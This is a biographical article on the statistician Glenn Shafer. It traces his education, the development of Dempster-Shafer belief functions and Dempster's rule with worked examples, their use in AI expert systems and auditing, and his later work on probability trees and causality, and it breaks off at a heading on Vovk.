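# Glenn Shafer: career, collaborations and main works

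## From Kansas to a Princeton doctorate, 1946-1973

Glenn Shafer, born in Kansas in 1946, is an American statistician and historian of probability. He taught at Princeton, at the University of Kansas and, from 1992 until he retired in 2025, at Rutgers University in New Jersey. According to *Glenn Shafer*, a Rutgers Business School faculty profile, he is still known mostly for his work in the 1970s and 1980s on the Dempster-Shafer theory, a theory of evidence in which belief in a statement and belief in its negation may add up to less than 1. Engineers and artificial intelligence researchers have applied it widely. He later worked with the mathematician Vladimir Vovk to build a second theory, which bases probability on betting games. Both theories stem from the question of what a probability means, which he settled on early in his doctoral studies.

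Shafer grew up on his parents' farm outside Caney, a small town near the Oklahoma border. In *Glenn Shafer*, a short biography, Aldrich, Dawid and colleagues (2022) report that by the end of high school he was milking ten cows of his own, named after national politicians, and thought seriously about becoming a dairy farmer. A six-week summer course at Princeton in 1963 had given him other interests. He returned to Princeton as an undergraduate in 1964 and hesitated between French, philosophy and mathematics before choosing mathematics at the last moment. In his intellectual autobiography, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) traces his interest in the history and philosophy of mathematics to the small library that his algebra teacher in Caney kept in a corner of her classroom.

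After graduating in 1968, he joined the Peace Corps and taught geometry to trainee surveyors in Afghanistan, then tried to find useful work on an American irrigation project in the Helmand Valley. He left after one year, convinced that both the surveying and irrigation schemes were unrealistic given the country's resources.

Shafer came to statistics more or less by accident. When he went to Berkeley in July 1969 to ask about graduate study, the mathematicians who advised applicants were on vacation. Lucien Le Cam, the adviser in the statistics department, was in his office and assured him that statisticians did mathematics too. Shafer studied at Berkeley for two quarters in 1970, spent 1970-71 at Harvard, and then moved to Princeton because his wife was unhappy in Boston.

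### Frequentists and Bayesians

At Berkeley, Shafer encountered the statistics of Jerzy Neyman, who still taught there, and Neyman's collaborator Egon Pearson. Neyman and Pearson treated probability as long-run frequency. In their view, a drug's true cure rate is a fixed number, so it makes no sense to ask how probable it is that the rate exceeds 60 percent. A statistician can instead choose a procedure and calculate how often it would give a wrong answer in repeated use. For example, a 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value 95 times in 100, but the 95 percent is not the probability that a particular interval contains that value.

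Shafer admired the mathematics and found the philosophy puzzling. Many of this school's theorems describe what happens as the sample size *n* grows without limit. At almost every meeting of Peter Bickel's class, Shafer asked how big *n* needed to be. Bickel took the question in good humor but could not answer it.

The main alternative was the subjective Bayesian view, which was gaining support around 1970 under the influence of Bruno de Finetti and Jimmie Savage. They took a probability to be a person's degree of belief. A person starts with prior probabilities and revises them by Bayes's theorem as data come in, so the cure rate can have a probability after all. De Finetti and Savage held that rationality requires this. Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can end up accepting a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But this argument assumes that for every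 bet a person has a price at which he would take either side.

Many statisticians borrowed from both camps. Frederick Mosteller, one of Shafer's teachers at Harvard, had used Bayesian methods in a well-known study of who wrote the Federalist papers. Shafer wanted a justification, however, and neither camp gave him one he believed. He found the rules of probability convincing for frequencies and objective chances, but not for degrees of belief.

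He preferred older writers. In an 1843 book, Augustin Cournot had thought it evident that some probabilities are objective and others subjective, and that some propositions may have no numerical probability at all. This seemed to Shafer "fresh and full of common sense". Each of his three universities happened to offer a course in the history of probability: F. N. David's at Berkeley in the spring of 1970, Arthur Dempster's at Harvard a year later, and Ivo Schneider's at Princeton in the fall of 1972. Historians had written little about the subject by then, and Shafer came to think this had helped him, because it let him suppose that old authors might have had insights his contemporaries had lost.

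Jacob Bernoulli mattered most to Shafer in the long run. Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi*, published eight years after his death, says that probability differs from certainty as a part differs from the whole, and it gives some probabilities for a statement and its negation that do not add up to 1. Shafer studied these non-additive probabilities in Schneider's seminar, when his own dissertation was more or less finished, so they seem to have been a precedent he was pleased to find rather than the dissertation's source. He was still arguing for Bernoulli's importance in the 1990s, in *The Significance of Jacob Bernoulli's Ars Conjectandi for the Philosophy of Probability*.

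### Fisher's problem and Dempster's answer

Dempster, a Canadian who had joined Harvard's new statistics department in 1958, was working on a problem left by the English statistician R. A. Fisher. Fisher wanted to find probabilities for an unknown quantity without the prior probabilities that Bayesian methods require. Suppose a scale's errors follow a known bell curve, centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1 gram, and the scale reads 10 grams. The true weight is 10 minus the error. Fisher would still believe in the bell curve for the error after seeing the reading, which gave him a bell curve for the weight, centered on 10. He called the result a fiducial distribution.

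Fisher published his first examples of the fiducial argument in 1930 and was still defending it in 1956, by which time most statisticians preferred Neyman's confidence intervals. Critics had shown, among other things, that the fiducial method could give more than one answer to the same problem. John Tukey, under whom Dempster had studied at Princeton, tried to organize Fisher's examples in a series of lectures in 1958 but found no general conclusion he could justify. In *Dissonance and Consistency according to Shackle and Shafer* (1981), the philosopher Isaac Levi traced the underlying problem to Fisher's desire for a numerically precise answer without a numerically precise prior, which is incompatible with Bayesian principles.

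Dempster gave up some of the precision. He was prompted by Fisher's failure to extend the argument to count data, according to *Arthur P. Dempster*, an obituary in the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *IMS Bulletin*. A coin toss shows the difficulty. Let *p* be the coin's unknown chance of landing heads. We can picture a toss as drawing a random number *u*, spread evenly between 0 and 1, with heads whenever *u* is no greater than *p*. If the coin lands heads, we learn only that *p* is at least *u*. If we still believe, as Fisher would, that *u* is spread evenly, then *p* lies somewhere in a random interval from *u* to 1.

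The statement that *p* is at least 1/2 must be true if *u* is at least 1/2, because the whole interval then lies in the upper half. This happens with probability 1/2. Otherwise the interval starts below 1/2, and the statement may be true or false. Dempster therefore gave the statement two probabilities. The lower probability, 1/2, is the probability that the statement must be true. The upper probability, here 1, is the probability that it could be true, and it always equals 1 minus the lower probability of the negation.

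More tosses narrow the gap. After a second head, the lower probability rises to 3/4. If the second toss is a tail instead, *p* has to lie between the two random numbers. We throw out the pairs that come in the wrong order, since no value of *p* fits them, and the statement then has a lower probability of 1/4 and an upper probability of 3/4. A Bayesian whose prior treats all values of *p* as equally likely gets a single number each time: 3/4 after one head, 1/2 after a head and a tail. Both fall inside Dempster's limits, but they depend on the prior.

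Dempster worked this out in a series of articles between 1966 and 1968. For data in *k* categories, he replaced the line from 0 to 1 with a simplex, the generalization of a triangle to more dimensions. People at Harvard had told Shafer that the articles were important, deep and hard to understand. He set out to understand them in the summer of 1971, after leaving Harvard. His first contribution was a set of postulates from which the simplex model follows.

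Even people who work on belief functions disagree about whether Dempster solved Fisher's problem. In *Reliable statistical inference using consonant belief functions*, a lecture at a school for researchers in the field, Martin (2025) described inference without prior information as unsolved and stated the goal of solving it.

### The dissertation

By the fall of 1971 Shafer had lost interest in coins and parameters as such. He wanted to use Dempster's calculus for ordinary evidence, which comes with no statistical model. The nineteenth-century logician William Donkin had described the theory of probabilities as being about how we should distribute our belief. Shafer took this literally, though most modern statisticians would have taken it as a figure of speech. He kept the word "probability" for objective chances and renamed Dempster's lower probabilities "degrees of belief". The result was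 his doctoral dissertation, *Allocations of Probability: A Theory of Partial Belief* (1973).

Its central idea is that a person may commit a portion of belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. Suppose a machine has stopped and exactly one of three parts has failed: the pump, the valve or the sensor. A noise suggests that the pump or the valve has failed, and a stain points weakly to the pump. An engineer might commit 0.5 of her belief to "pump or valve" and 0.2 to "pump", and leave the remaining 0.3 on the whole set of three, where it favors no part over another.

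In general, write *m*(B) for the portion committed to the set B and to nothing narrower. The portions are never negative, they add up to 1, and the empty set gets none. The degree of belief in a set A is then the total of all portions committed to A or to sets inside it:

Bel(A) = sum of *m*(B) over all B contained in A.

A function Bel built this way is a belief function. For the machine it gives these values:

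| Statement | Belief in it | Belief in its negation | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Valve | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Sensor | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pump or valve | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

The engineer believes "pump or valve" to degree 0.7, but her separate beliefs in the pump and the valve add up to only 0.2. The remaining 0.5 supports the pair without supporting either one individually. Ordinary probability does not allow this, because it is the special case in which every portion of belief goes to a single possibility. In that case, belief in a statement and belief in its negation always add up to 1.

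Before she has any evidence, the engineer can express complete ignorance in Shafer's scheme by leaving all of her belief, the full 1, on the whole set. Every narrower statement then has belief 0 and upper probability 1, and so does its negation. A Bayesian who expresses ignorance by treating the three parts alike must give each a probability of 1/3, which means odds of two to one against the pump. If the Bayesian then notices that the machine has two sensors and lists them separately, the pump's probability drops to 1/4, although she has learned nothing about the pump. Under Shafer's scheme, the degree of belief in the pump stays at 0 however long the list grows. This advantage has limits once evidence comes in, because the share of belief that falls under "don't know" is sensitive to the analyst's choice of variables, as Dempster recognized in his later work.

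Shafer's dissertation was far more general than this. He wanted a theory as abstract as the standard axioms of probability, one that would also cover infinite sets. He began with axioms for Bel, including the rule that Bel(A or B) is at least Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A and B) and matching inequalities for three or more statements. For ordinary probabilities, these inequalities are equalities. He then proved a representation theorem, which shows that any function obeying the axioms comes from portions of belief, each allocated to the most specific statement it supports. He also stated Dempster's rule, the method for combining belief functions that rest on independent bodies of evidence, in the same general form.

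Geoff Watson, the chair of Princeton's statistics department, also chaired Shafer's thesis committee. The other members were Dempster and Gil Hunt, a well-known probabilist from the mathematics department. Hunt certified that the mathematics was sound, and Shafer suspects that Hunt was the only person who read the thesis at the time. Shafer submitted the thesis in May 1973 and defended it in September.

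A couple of years later he discovered that André Revuz, a student of the French mathematician Gustave Choquet, had published the representation theorem long before. Shafer had thought this theorem the most important part of his dissertation. He generalized it and sent it to the *Annals of Probability*, which published it as *Allocations of Probability* (1979). The abstract mentions Choquet's work as one route to the result. Shafer also offered the journal the half on Dempster's rule, but the editor turned it down, saying that too few readers would be interested. Revuz's priority did not affect Shafer's use of the mathematics, which is what later readers took from his work.

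### Dempster and Shafer

Dempster and Shafer did not develop Dempster-Shafer theory together. Dempster built the mathematics in the 1960s for statistical inference, and Shafer rebuilt it in the 1970s as a theory of evidence. Jeff Barnett joined their names in 1981. In July 2026, Shafer's *Curriculum Vitae for Glenn Shafer* listed 117 articles, none of them written with Dempster. The only joint publication it listed was a two-page foreword, under "Other Contributions".

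Shafer and Dempster were still close. They corresponded while Shafer was at Princeton, and he sometimes traveled to Cambridge to see his former teacher. Dempster wrote the foreword to Shafer's 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. According to the IMS Bulletin, he praised the book for freeing his theory from "the narrow statistical confines of random sampling". *Tribute to Arthur Dempster* (Shafer, 2005) gives Shafer's remarks at Dempster's retirement dinner, where he said that the Harvard seminar of 1971 "has defined my intellectual interests for these 35 years". He also recalled Dempster's long silences and said that their often silent conversation was not over.

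Dempster and Shafer wrote the foreword to Yager and Liu's *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (2008), an anthology that Dempster had suggested and that both men advised on. They concede that people were still asking the questions of the 1980s, such as how to tell whether bodies of evidence are independent, and that mathematical statistics, where the theory began, had hardly accepted it. They also admit that neither of them had made the theory his top priority for two decades. They call it a way of using probability, which is slightly at odds with the young Shafer's wish to reserve that word for objective chance.

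Dempster did go back to it, and it was his main work for his last two decades of research. In 2021 he and three younger colleagues published a practical method of computing with the simplex model that had first interested Shafer fifty years earlier, and Shafer wrote one of the published discussions. Dempster died on January 30, 2026, at the age of 96, according to the Harvard Department of Statistics' *Arthur P. Dempster Obituary* (2026). Other statisticians cite him far more often for the EM algorithm, a method for handling incomplete data. The 1977 paper on it has more than 70,000 citations, but Dempster thought belief functions were his more important legacy.

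## A Mathematical Theory of Evidence and the Kansas years, 1973-1992

Shafer joined Princeton's statistics department as an assistant professor in the fall of 1973. He had little teaching to do and was soon preoccupied with how the strength of evidence changes as the possibilities under consideration are divided more finely. Anyone who weighs evidence has to start from a list of possibilities, which Shafer called a frame of discernment, and can nearly always make the list finer. A detective who suspects an inside job, for example, needs a list that separates insiders from outsiders.

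Shafer first defined the weight of a single item of evidence that supports a statement to degree *p* and leaves the rest of the belief uncommitted. He set this weight at −log(1 − *p*) so that the weights of independent items add up. For example, using natural logarithms, items that support the same statement to degrees 0.6 and 0.7 have weights of 0.92 and 1.20, and their total of 2.12 corresponds to a degree of belief of 0.88. Shafer conjectured that refining the list never reduces the total weight of evidence against a statement.

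He had no proof, but the conjecture seemed very important to him, and he started an article to explain why. He first had to explain belief functions and how to combine them, and the article grew into a book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). Readers paid little attention to the conjecture, even after Nevin Zhang proved its main point. They liked the introductory chapters, which dealt only with finite lists of possibilities and needed none of the harder mathematics in his dissertation. In his *Foreword* to a later collection of research on belief functions, Shafer wrote that his most influential contributions had been simplifications. He also came to think the book did well because it left so much for others to do.

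Wiley was eager to publish the book and would have marketed it well, but it would have charged around $20, which Shafer thought too much for many readers. He also believed that a nonprofit publisher should issue research paid for by a government grant. Princeton University Press agreed to sell a paperback for about $10, and he insisted on a contract with no royalties. In the 1980s the press routinely told bookstores that the book was out of print when only the paperback had run out. The book has nevertheless been cited tens of thousands of times, according to Aldrich and colleagues.

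Shortly before *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* appeared, Shafer left Princeton for the mathematics department at the University of Kansas. Geoff Watson, his department chair at Princeton, warned him that mathematicians don't know how to treat statisticians. Shafer replied that he could get along with anyone and that Kansas was home.

### Dempster's rule

Shafer (2016), in the talk *Probability judgement*, explained Dempster's rule with two friends, Betty and Sally, who report on whether a tree limb has fallen on his car. Suppose that Betty is reliable with probability 0.6 and Sally with probability 0.7, independently of each other. Whatever a reliable friend says is true. An unreliable friend may be right or wrong, so her report gives us no reason to believe anything. There are four cases:

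| Who is reliable | Probability | If both say a limb fell | If Betty says it fell and Sally says it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.42 | It fell | Impossible |
| Betty only | 0.18 | It fell | It fell |
| Sally only | 0.28 | It fell | It didn't fall |
| Neither | 0.12 | No conclusion | No conclusion |

If both friends say a limb fell, one must have fallen unless both friends are unreliable. The degree of belief that a limb fell is therefore 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88. The other 0.12 stays uncommitted, and the degree of belief that no limb fell is zero. George Hooper, later a bishop, published this calculation for agreeing witnesses in 1699.

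If the friends contradict each other, they cannot both be reliable, so we strike out the 0.42. The remaining cases add up to 0.58, and we divide each by 0.58 to bring the total back to 1. This gives a belief of about 0.31 that a limb fell and 0.48 that none did, with 0.21 uncommitted.

The general rule works the same way. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the portions of belief that two bodies of evidence commit to various sets of possibilities. We multiply each portion in *m*₁ by each portion in *m*₂ and give the product to the overlap of the two sets. Where the sets do not overlap, the products count as conflict. If the conflict totals *K*, we discard it and divide everything else by 1 − *K*, a step known as normalization:

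*m*(C) = [sum of *m*₁(A) × *m*₂(B) over all A and B whose overlap is C] / (1 − *K*).

The article that Shafer most enjoyed writing applied the rule to his own house, in the country north of Lawrence. He wanted to remove the wall between the kitchen and an adjoining room, and he wondered which of the two rooms was the original building. One had a concrete floor and the other an oak floor. Two of his five clues were that the wall had probably once been an outside wall (which he scored at 0.80) and that it seemed to stand on the concrete floor (0.98). Neither clue settles the matter alone, but together they favor the concrete room, because a wall on the concrete floor could hardly have been the outer wall of an older oak room. Their combined support is 0.80 × 0.98, or about 0.78. The total rose to 0.98 when he added signs of an old roof over the concrete room, a weak footing under the oak floor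 and a neighbor's opinion, which he scored at only 0.08.

Shafer also did a Bayesian analysis, for which he had to judge how much more likely each clue was under some possibilities than under others, and again got 0.98. Because he judged the same clues both times, the match is little evidence about which method is better, but it does show that either can handle everyday evidence that comes with no statistical model.

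### Objections to the rule

Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy sets, reviewed Shafer's book in 1984, and his example of two doctors became the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. One doctor gives a patient a 0.99 chance of meningitis and a 0.01 chance of a brain tumor. The other gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumor. A tumor is the only diagnosis they share, and it gets 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and rescales, so belief in a tumor becomes 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. People still argue about this result. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) calls it "dictatorial" and proposes a different calculus.

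The usual reply is that the example misuses the rule. It assumes that both doctors are completely reliable, and if they are, the tumor is the only possibility left, because each doctor has ruled out the other's favored diagnosis. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) makes this point and describes a remedy called discounting, where the analyst moves some of each expert's belief to "don't know" before combining. Shafer's book already included a method for this. A 1 percent chance that each doctor's report is worthless is enough to lower belief in the tumor from 1 to about 0.015 and give meningitis and concussion about 0.49 each.

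This resolves the example but also shows how unstable the rule is when evidence conflicts this badly. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that discounting beforehand cannot solve every such problem. Zadeh and Ralescu (1986), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, objected to normalization itself, particularly where the inputs are ordinary probability distributions, as the doctors' opinions are. The Belgian researcher Philippe Smets preferred to skip normalization, which lets an analyst keep the conflict as a separate number and read it as a measure of how far the sources contradict each other.

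The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that Dempster's rule requires independent bodies of evidence, but Shafer left it to intuition to decide which ones are independent, whereas Bayesian theory at least has a definition. Shafer replied that Bayesians also judge independence by intuition, because "the machinery does not tell us whether to make the judgement." Their definition applies once someone has written down a joint probability distribution, and writing it down already involves judging what is independent of what.

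Shafer advised looking for a shared source of error and including it explicitly in the analysis. If Betty and Sally both say they heard a burglar, but a dog could have misled them both, their reports are not independent and the rule for combining evidence does not apply directly. But we can add the dog to the list of possibilities and then combine three separate items: the evidence about the dog, Betty's reliability and Sally's reliability.

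Shafer was right that Bayesians need this judgment too, but that hardly makes it easier for someone using his rule. In *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief* (2018), he tried to say more exactly what it involves. He listed the judgments that the rule requires, conceded that it is easy to find cases where they are clearly wrong, and said that existing applications would benefit from a systematic check.

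The Bayesians' broadest charge against Shafer was irrationality. In 1986 he explained in *Statistical Science* why Jimmie Savage's axioms for rational choice did not convince him. John Pratt responded that people who depart from those axioms are incoherent or "irrational", and that looking for other kinds of rationality is "a waste of time". Shafer thought this egregiously unfair. The psychologist Amos Tversky told him privately that such rhetoric was excessive, but admitted that he also agreed with Pratt's collaborator Howard Raiffa when they talked. Tversky advised Shafer to take criticism calmly. Shafer did not always manage to, and his tone sometimes became more strident, especially in book reviews. The physicist E. T. Jaynes later called him a "fanatical anti-Bayesian".

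### Tversky and constructed probabilities

Shafer had met Tversky at Stanford, where Shafer spent most of 1978-79 on a National Science Foundation fellowship. Tversky was already famous for his work with Daniel Kahneman on how people's untrained reasoning violates the rules of probability. He asked whether belief functions were meant to describe how people think or prescribe how they should. Shafer answered that they did neither. He thought people construct degrees of belief from evidence and argument, and that the result may be more or less convincing. He saw Bayesian probabilities the same way, so he answered the charge of irrationality by arguing that no calculus is a norm and that departing from one is therefore not irrational.

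Tversky and his colleague David Krantz, both experts on the theory of measurement, wanted a deeper account of the scale on which the theory measures the strength of evidence. Shafer replied with a set of standard examples with known chances. A Bayesian who gives a statement a probability of 0.7 is comparing her evidence to a game in which chance makes the statement true 70 percent of the time. Someone who uses belief functions instead compares the evidence to a witness who is reliable 70 percent of the time or, more generally, to a coded message. Someone picks a code at random, with known chances, and sends a message whose meaning depends on the code. We see the message but not the code. If there is a 0.5 chance of a code under which the message means "pump or valve", we commit 0.5 of our belief to that pair, like the engineer with the stopped machine.

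This also explains why Shafer resisted a common reading of his theory. Peter Williams and other reviewers interpreted a degree of belief as a cautious betting rate, or the lowest value in a range of possible probabilities. Shafer agreed that one could build a theory on that idea, as Peter Walley later did, but he considered it a different theory, with different standard examples.

In the report *Weighing Evidence*, Shafer and Tversky (1983) compared theories of probability to languages, and judging a probability to a mental experiment that needs a good design. For example, we could guess how many eggs the United States produces each day by estimating the number of chickens and how many eggs each one lays. Most of us would do better to estimate the number of people and how many eggs each one eats, because we know more about that. Similarly, a Bayesian design may suit one problem and a design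 based on belief functions another. The better design is the one that leads to the more convincing argument from the evidence.

The published version, *Languages and designs for probability judgment*, appeared in *Cognitive Science* in 1985. The idea found support among people who worked on belief functions but little among Bayesians. Its obvious weakness is that it has no rule for choosing between two designs that give different answers. Shafer and Tversky acknowledged that we often cannot check a probability judgment against the truth the way we could check a land survey.

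### Artificial intelligence

Apart from Dempster and Shafer, only one person published a journal article on belief functions in the 1970s. Then in August 1981, three papers at an artificial intelligence conference in Vancouver recommended Shafer's book as a way to reason under uncertainty. Jeff Barnett of Northrop gave Dempster-Shafer theory its name in one of them, and for years afterwards he apologized to Shafer for not calling it the Shafer-Dempster theory. Tom Garvey's group at the research institute SRI called it evidential reasoning, and Leonard Friedman of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory called it plausible inference.

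Although they were in three different places, all of them had heard of the book from John Lowrance, a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts who used belief functions in his dissertation. He had toured the California laboratories in 1980 to give a job talk, and he later joined Garvey's group. Lowrance got his copy from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who had received it from a colleague, Dick Duda. Lowrance later built a system on the theory that several federal intelligence agencies adopted.

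The theory suited expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. MYCIN, a medical program developed at Stanford, was one of the best known. Medical evidence often points to a group of diseases without favoring any one of them. Jean Gordon and Edward Shortliffe illustrated this in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, a chapter on the theory's relevance to MYCIN. Their patient has jaundice caused by blocked bile flow, and the possible causes are hepatitis, cirrhosis, a gallstone and pancreatic cancer. A finding that locates the problem inside the liver supports "hepatitis or cirrhosis". With a belief function, the program can use that finding even if the specialists haven't given a separate probability for each disease.

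Shafer received invitations to speak from across the United States and Europe, and his grants grew. His c.v. lists $7,705 from the National Science Foundation for 1978-79 and $255,197 for work on belief functions in artificial intelligence in 1986-89. But he never quite became a computer scientist. In 1984 he submitted a paper on dependent evidence to the field's main American conference, which rejected it. He later conceded that it hardly looked like a computer science paper.

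### The business school and local computation

Watson's warning about mathematicians proved partly right. Kansas made Shafer an associate professor in 1978 and a full professor in 1983, but at one point the university promoted him against the recommendation of the mathematics faculty. He then led a campaign for a separate statistics department. Every statistician on campus supported it, and Frederick Mosteller, Ingram Olkin and Dennis Lindley, three of the most respected people in the field, came to Kansas to help make the case, but the administration refused. Moving Shafer to the business school was easier, and he became a professor there in 1984.

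There he started a seminar and found two close collaborators. Prakash Shenoy had worked on game theory and decision theory, and Rajendra Srivastava was a physicist who had become an accountant. With Shenoy, Shafer worked on making computation with belief functions feasible. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and a belief function can assign a portion of belief to any set of those combinations. The number of such sets has more than 300 digits.

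Gordon and Shortliffe had sent Shafer a method that got around this by approximation when the hypotheses form a tree, as diseases do when doctors group them into families. Shafer saw that the approximation was unnecessary, and he and a graduate student, Roger Logan, worked out the details. Members of the seminar then realized that the same approach would work far more widely. In *Propagation of Belief Functions* (1988), Shenoy, Shafer and Mellouli credited the computer scientist Judea Pearl with the basic idea of local computation, which he had developed for Bayesian probabilities, and described their own contribution as extending it to belief functions.

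Suppose that one item of evidence relates X to Y, another relates Y to Z, and we want to know about X. We could combine everything into one large calculation over all three variables. But it is enough to work out what the evidence on Y and Z implies about Y alone, and then combine that result with the evidence on X and Y. In the Bayesian case, this amounts to moving a factor outside a sum:

sum over *y* and *z* of *f*(*x*, *y*) *g*(*y*, *z*) = sum over *y* of *f*(*x*, *y*) × [sum over *z* of *g*(*y*, *z*)].

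The amount of computation saved grows quickly with the number of variables. A full table for 20 yes-or-no variables has more than a million entries, but if the variables form a chain in which each is directly related only to its neighbors, 19 tables with four entries each are enough. The method needs groups of variables that fit together in a tree. When the evidence doesn't produce such groups, we have to merge some of them, and the amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the largest group.

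Shenoy and Shafer (1988), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Bayesian and Belief-function Propagation*, asked what a calculus must be like for this shortcut to work. They needed only two operations, combining items of evidence and reducing a result to fewer variables, and three axioms:

- The order in which we combine items makes no difference.
- The order in which we drop variables makes no difference.
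- If a variable appears in only one of two items, we can drop it before combining them and get the same result as if we had dropped it afterwards.

The last axiom keeps the calculations small. Bayesian probability satisfies all three axioms, using multiplication to combine and addition to drop variables. Belief functions also satisfy them, using Dempster's rule to combine. The fuller version of the paper, published in 1990, was the most influential product of the collaboration. In 1991, Shafer noticed that methods for databases and for solving linear equations follow much the same pattern. He put the project aside because he considered it too ambitious, but Jürg Kohlas and others continued it.

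Srivastava introduced auditing as an application of belief functions. Auditors may sample a company's accounts statistically, but most of their evidence is of other kinds, such as letters from customers or the quality of the company's own controls. Standard advice on combining the risks in an audit already resembled Hooper's rules for witnesses. With money from the accounting firm Peat Marwick, Shafer, Shenoy and Srivastava built a program called Auditor's Assistant. Shafer and Srivastava published belief-function formulas for audit risk in *The Accounting Review* in 1992. Srivastava wanted to patent one of their algorithms, but Shafer did not.

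In 1988 Shafer became the business school's Ronald G. Harper Distinguished Professor. Harper, a Kansas graduate, had built a business on an algorithm for choosing store locations. By the 1980s he was advertising the algorithm as artificial intelligence, and he paid for a chair in that subject. Shenoy held the chair after Shafer left.

### Shafer and Pearl

*Readings in Uncertain Reasoning* (Shafer and Pearl, 1990) collected pioneering articles on probabilistic expert systems and the Dempster-Shafer theory. The editors were friends who disagreed. Pearl introduced the chapter on Bayesian methods and Shafer the one on belief functions. That year the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning* printed a long review of belief functions by Shafer, followed by a critique by Pearl (1990) that assessed the theory against the Bayesian approach.

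Pearl eventually found an interpretation that satisfied him, and in a 1999 message to other researchers he described a degree of belief as the probability that a statement is provable from the evidence, not that it is true. This fits the two witnesses well, since 0.88 is the probability that at least one of them is reliable, in which case the limb must have fallen. It also suggests a limit on the theory's use, since someone deciding whether to call a tow truck may care more about whether the limb fell than about whether the reports prove it.

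In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), Shafer was "somewhat disappointed" that the debate was still about interpretation when he wanted to see more applications. He doubted that people would agree on what belief functions mean until they agreed on what probability means. By then he felt he had said what he had to say about belief functions, and he was spending more of his time on probability trees.

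## Rutgers and the books with Vovk and Gammerman, 1992-2022

Shafer left Kansas in 1992 to live with his wife, the historian Nell Irvin Painter, who taught at Princeton. They had met in Palo Alto while he was on leave at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, and he had spent three years commuting between Kansas and New Jersey. He joined the Department of Accounting and Information Systems at Rutgers Business School. According to Aldrich and colleagues, the department was interested in him because expert systems for auditing used Dempster-Shafer theory and his other work was relevant to information systems. He taught auditing, information systems, statistics and finance, but his research had turned to other subjects.

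He had gone to Palo Alto in 1988 to begin a book called *The Unity and Diversity of Probability*, which would show how the frequentist, Bayesian and other views fit together. He never finished it, but he used the title for an article in *Statistical Science* in 1990. He worked on two ideas from the project for the next thirty years. One was that probability theory should begin with probability trees, diagrams of how events can unfold in time. The other was that the different meanings of probability all come from an ideal picture of a betting game.

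### Why time matters

The first idea grew out of a doubt about Thomas Bayes's argument that when we learn that B has happened, we should change our probability for A from P(A) to P(A and B)/P(B). Shafer studied the argument in the fall of 1972, in Ivo Schneider's seminar at Princeton, and published a critique of it in the *Annals of Statistics* in 1982.

Shafer accepted this when B is settled before A. In that case the rule follows from the way a game of chance unfolds, as Abraham De Moivre and others had argued before Bayes. But Bayes also applied the rule when A is settled first and we then hear about B without knowing what happened to A. Shafer thought Bayes's argument for this second case was not a proof, because it depends on a judgment that our learning about B has nothing to do with whether A happened.

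For example, suppose a friend rolls a die out of our sight and tells us that the number is even. The rule raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3, which is correct if she had promised to tell us whether the number was odd or even. But suppose she says "more than three" whenever that is true, and mentions odd or even only when it isn't. Then "even" means she rolled a two, so the probability of a six is zero. Shafer concluded that a conditional probability is valid as a degree of belief only if we settled beforehand what we might learn and when.

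Modern textbooks follow the axioms that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, which start from a set of final outcomes and assign probabilities to them. The textbooks define conditional probability as the ratio P(A and B)/P(B) and add the order of events later as extra structure. Shafer wanted to start from a tree, where each branching point has its own probabilities for what happens next.

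### The Art of Causal Conjecture

In early 1992, as he prepared to move, Shafer saw that trees could also explain what causes are. Researchers in artificial intelligence and statistics, including his friend Judea Pearl, were representing causes with graphs, in which arrows connect variables such as smoking and cancer. Shafer thought this superficial, because a variable only records the outcome of what may be many small steps, and he regarded the steps themselves as the causes. Pearl objected that causal relations must be lawlike, not isolated events. Shafer agreed, but he thought the laws governed nature's probabilities for the next step, not the relations between whatever variables we can measure.

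His simplest result was that causally independent events are also independent in the usual sense. Two events are independent in the usual sense if the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities. Shafer called them causally independent if no step in nature's tree changes the probabilities of both. Let *p* and *q* be the current probabilities of two causally independent events. At each step, the average of the possible new values of *p* equals the old value, and the same is true of *q*. Because *p* and *q* never change at the same step, the average of their product also stays the same. By the end, each probability has become 1 or 0, and the product is 1 only if both events have happened, so its average is the probability that both happen. That probability therefore equals the product of *p* and *q* at the start.

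Independent events can still have common causes. If we roll a fair four-sided die, "1 or 2" and "1 or 3" are independent events, but a single roll decides both. So when we observe independence in data, we can only conjecture that the events have no common causes. Shafer's title refers to this kind of conjecture.

Shafer organized a seminar on causality with members of Princeton's philosophy department in the fall of 1992 and extended the result to conditional independence, the relation causal graphs are based on. For the next two years he didn't want to talk about anything else. In *The Art of Causal Conjecture* (1996), he argued that trees can represent causality more deeply and flexibly than graphs can. A tree can show, for example, that doctors do a biopsy only if a scan finds something. In a graph, the biopsy result is a variable like any other, so the analyst needs a value for it even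 when a patient never had a biopsy.

This detail means that trees require a lot of computation. A graph of 30 yes-or-no variables has 30 points, but a tree that branches on every variable has more than a billion endpoints. Aldrich and colleagues say the amount of computation is often prohibitive, but that more applications are becoming practical.

Shafer thought the book as important as *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, but it was far less successful. He later decided that it covered too much, since he had cataloged all the many versions of conditional independence he had found, each with its own causal meaning. He did get funding for the subject at Rutgers, including the largest grant on his c.v., $338,114 from the National Science Foundation for work on representing causality in auditing from 1999 to 2002. By then, however, most of his attention had shifted to a book with Vladimir Vovk.

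### Vovk

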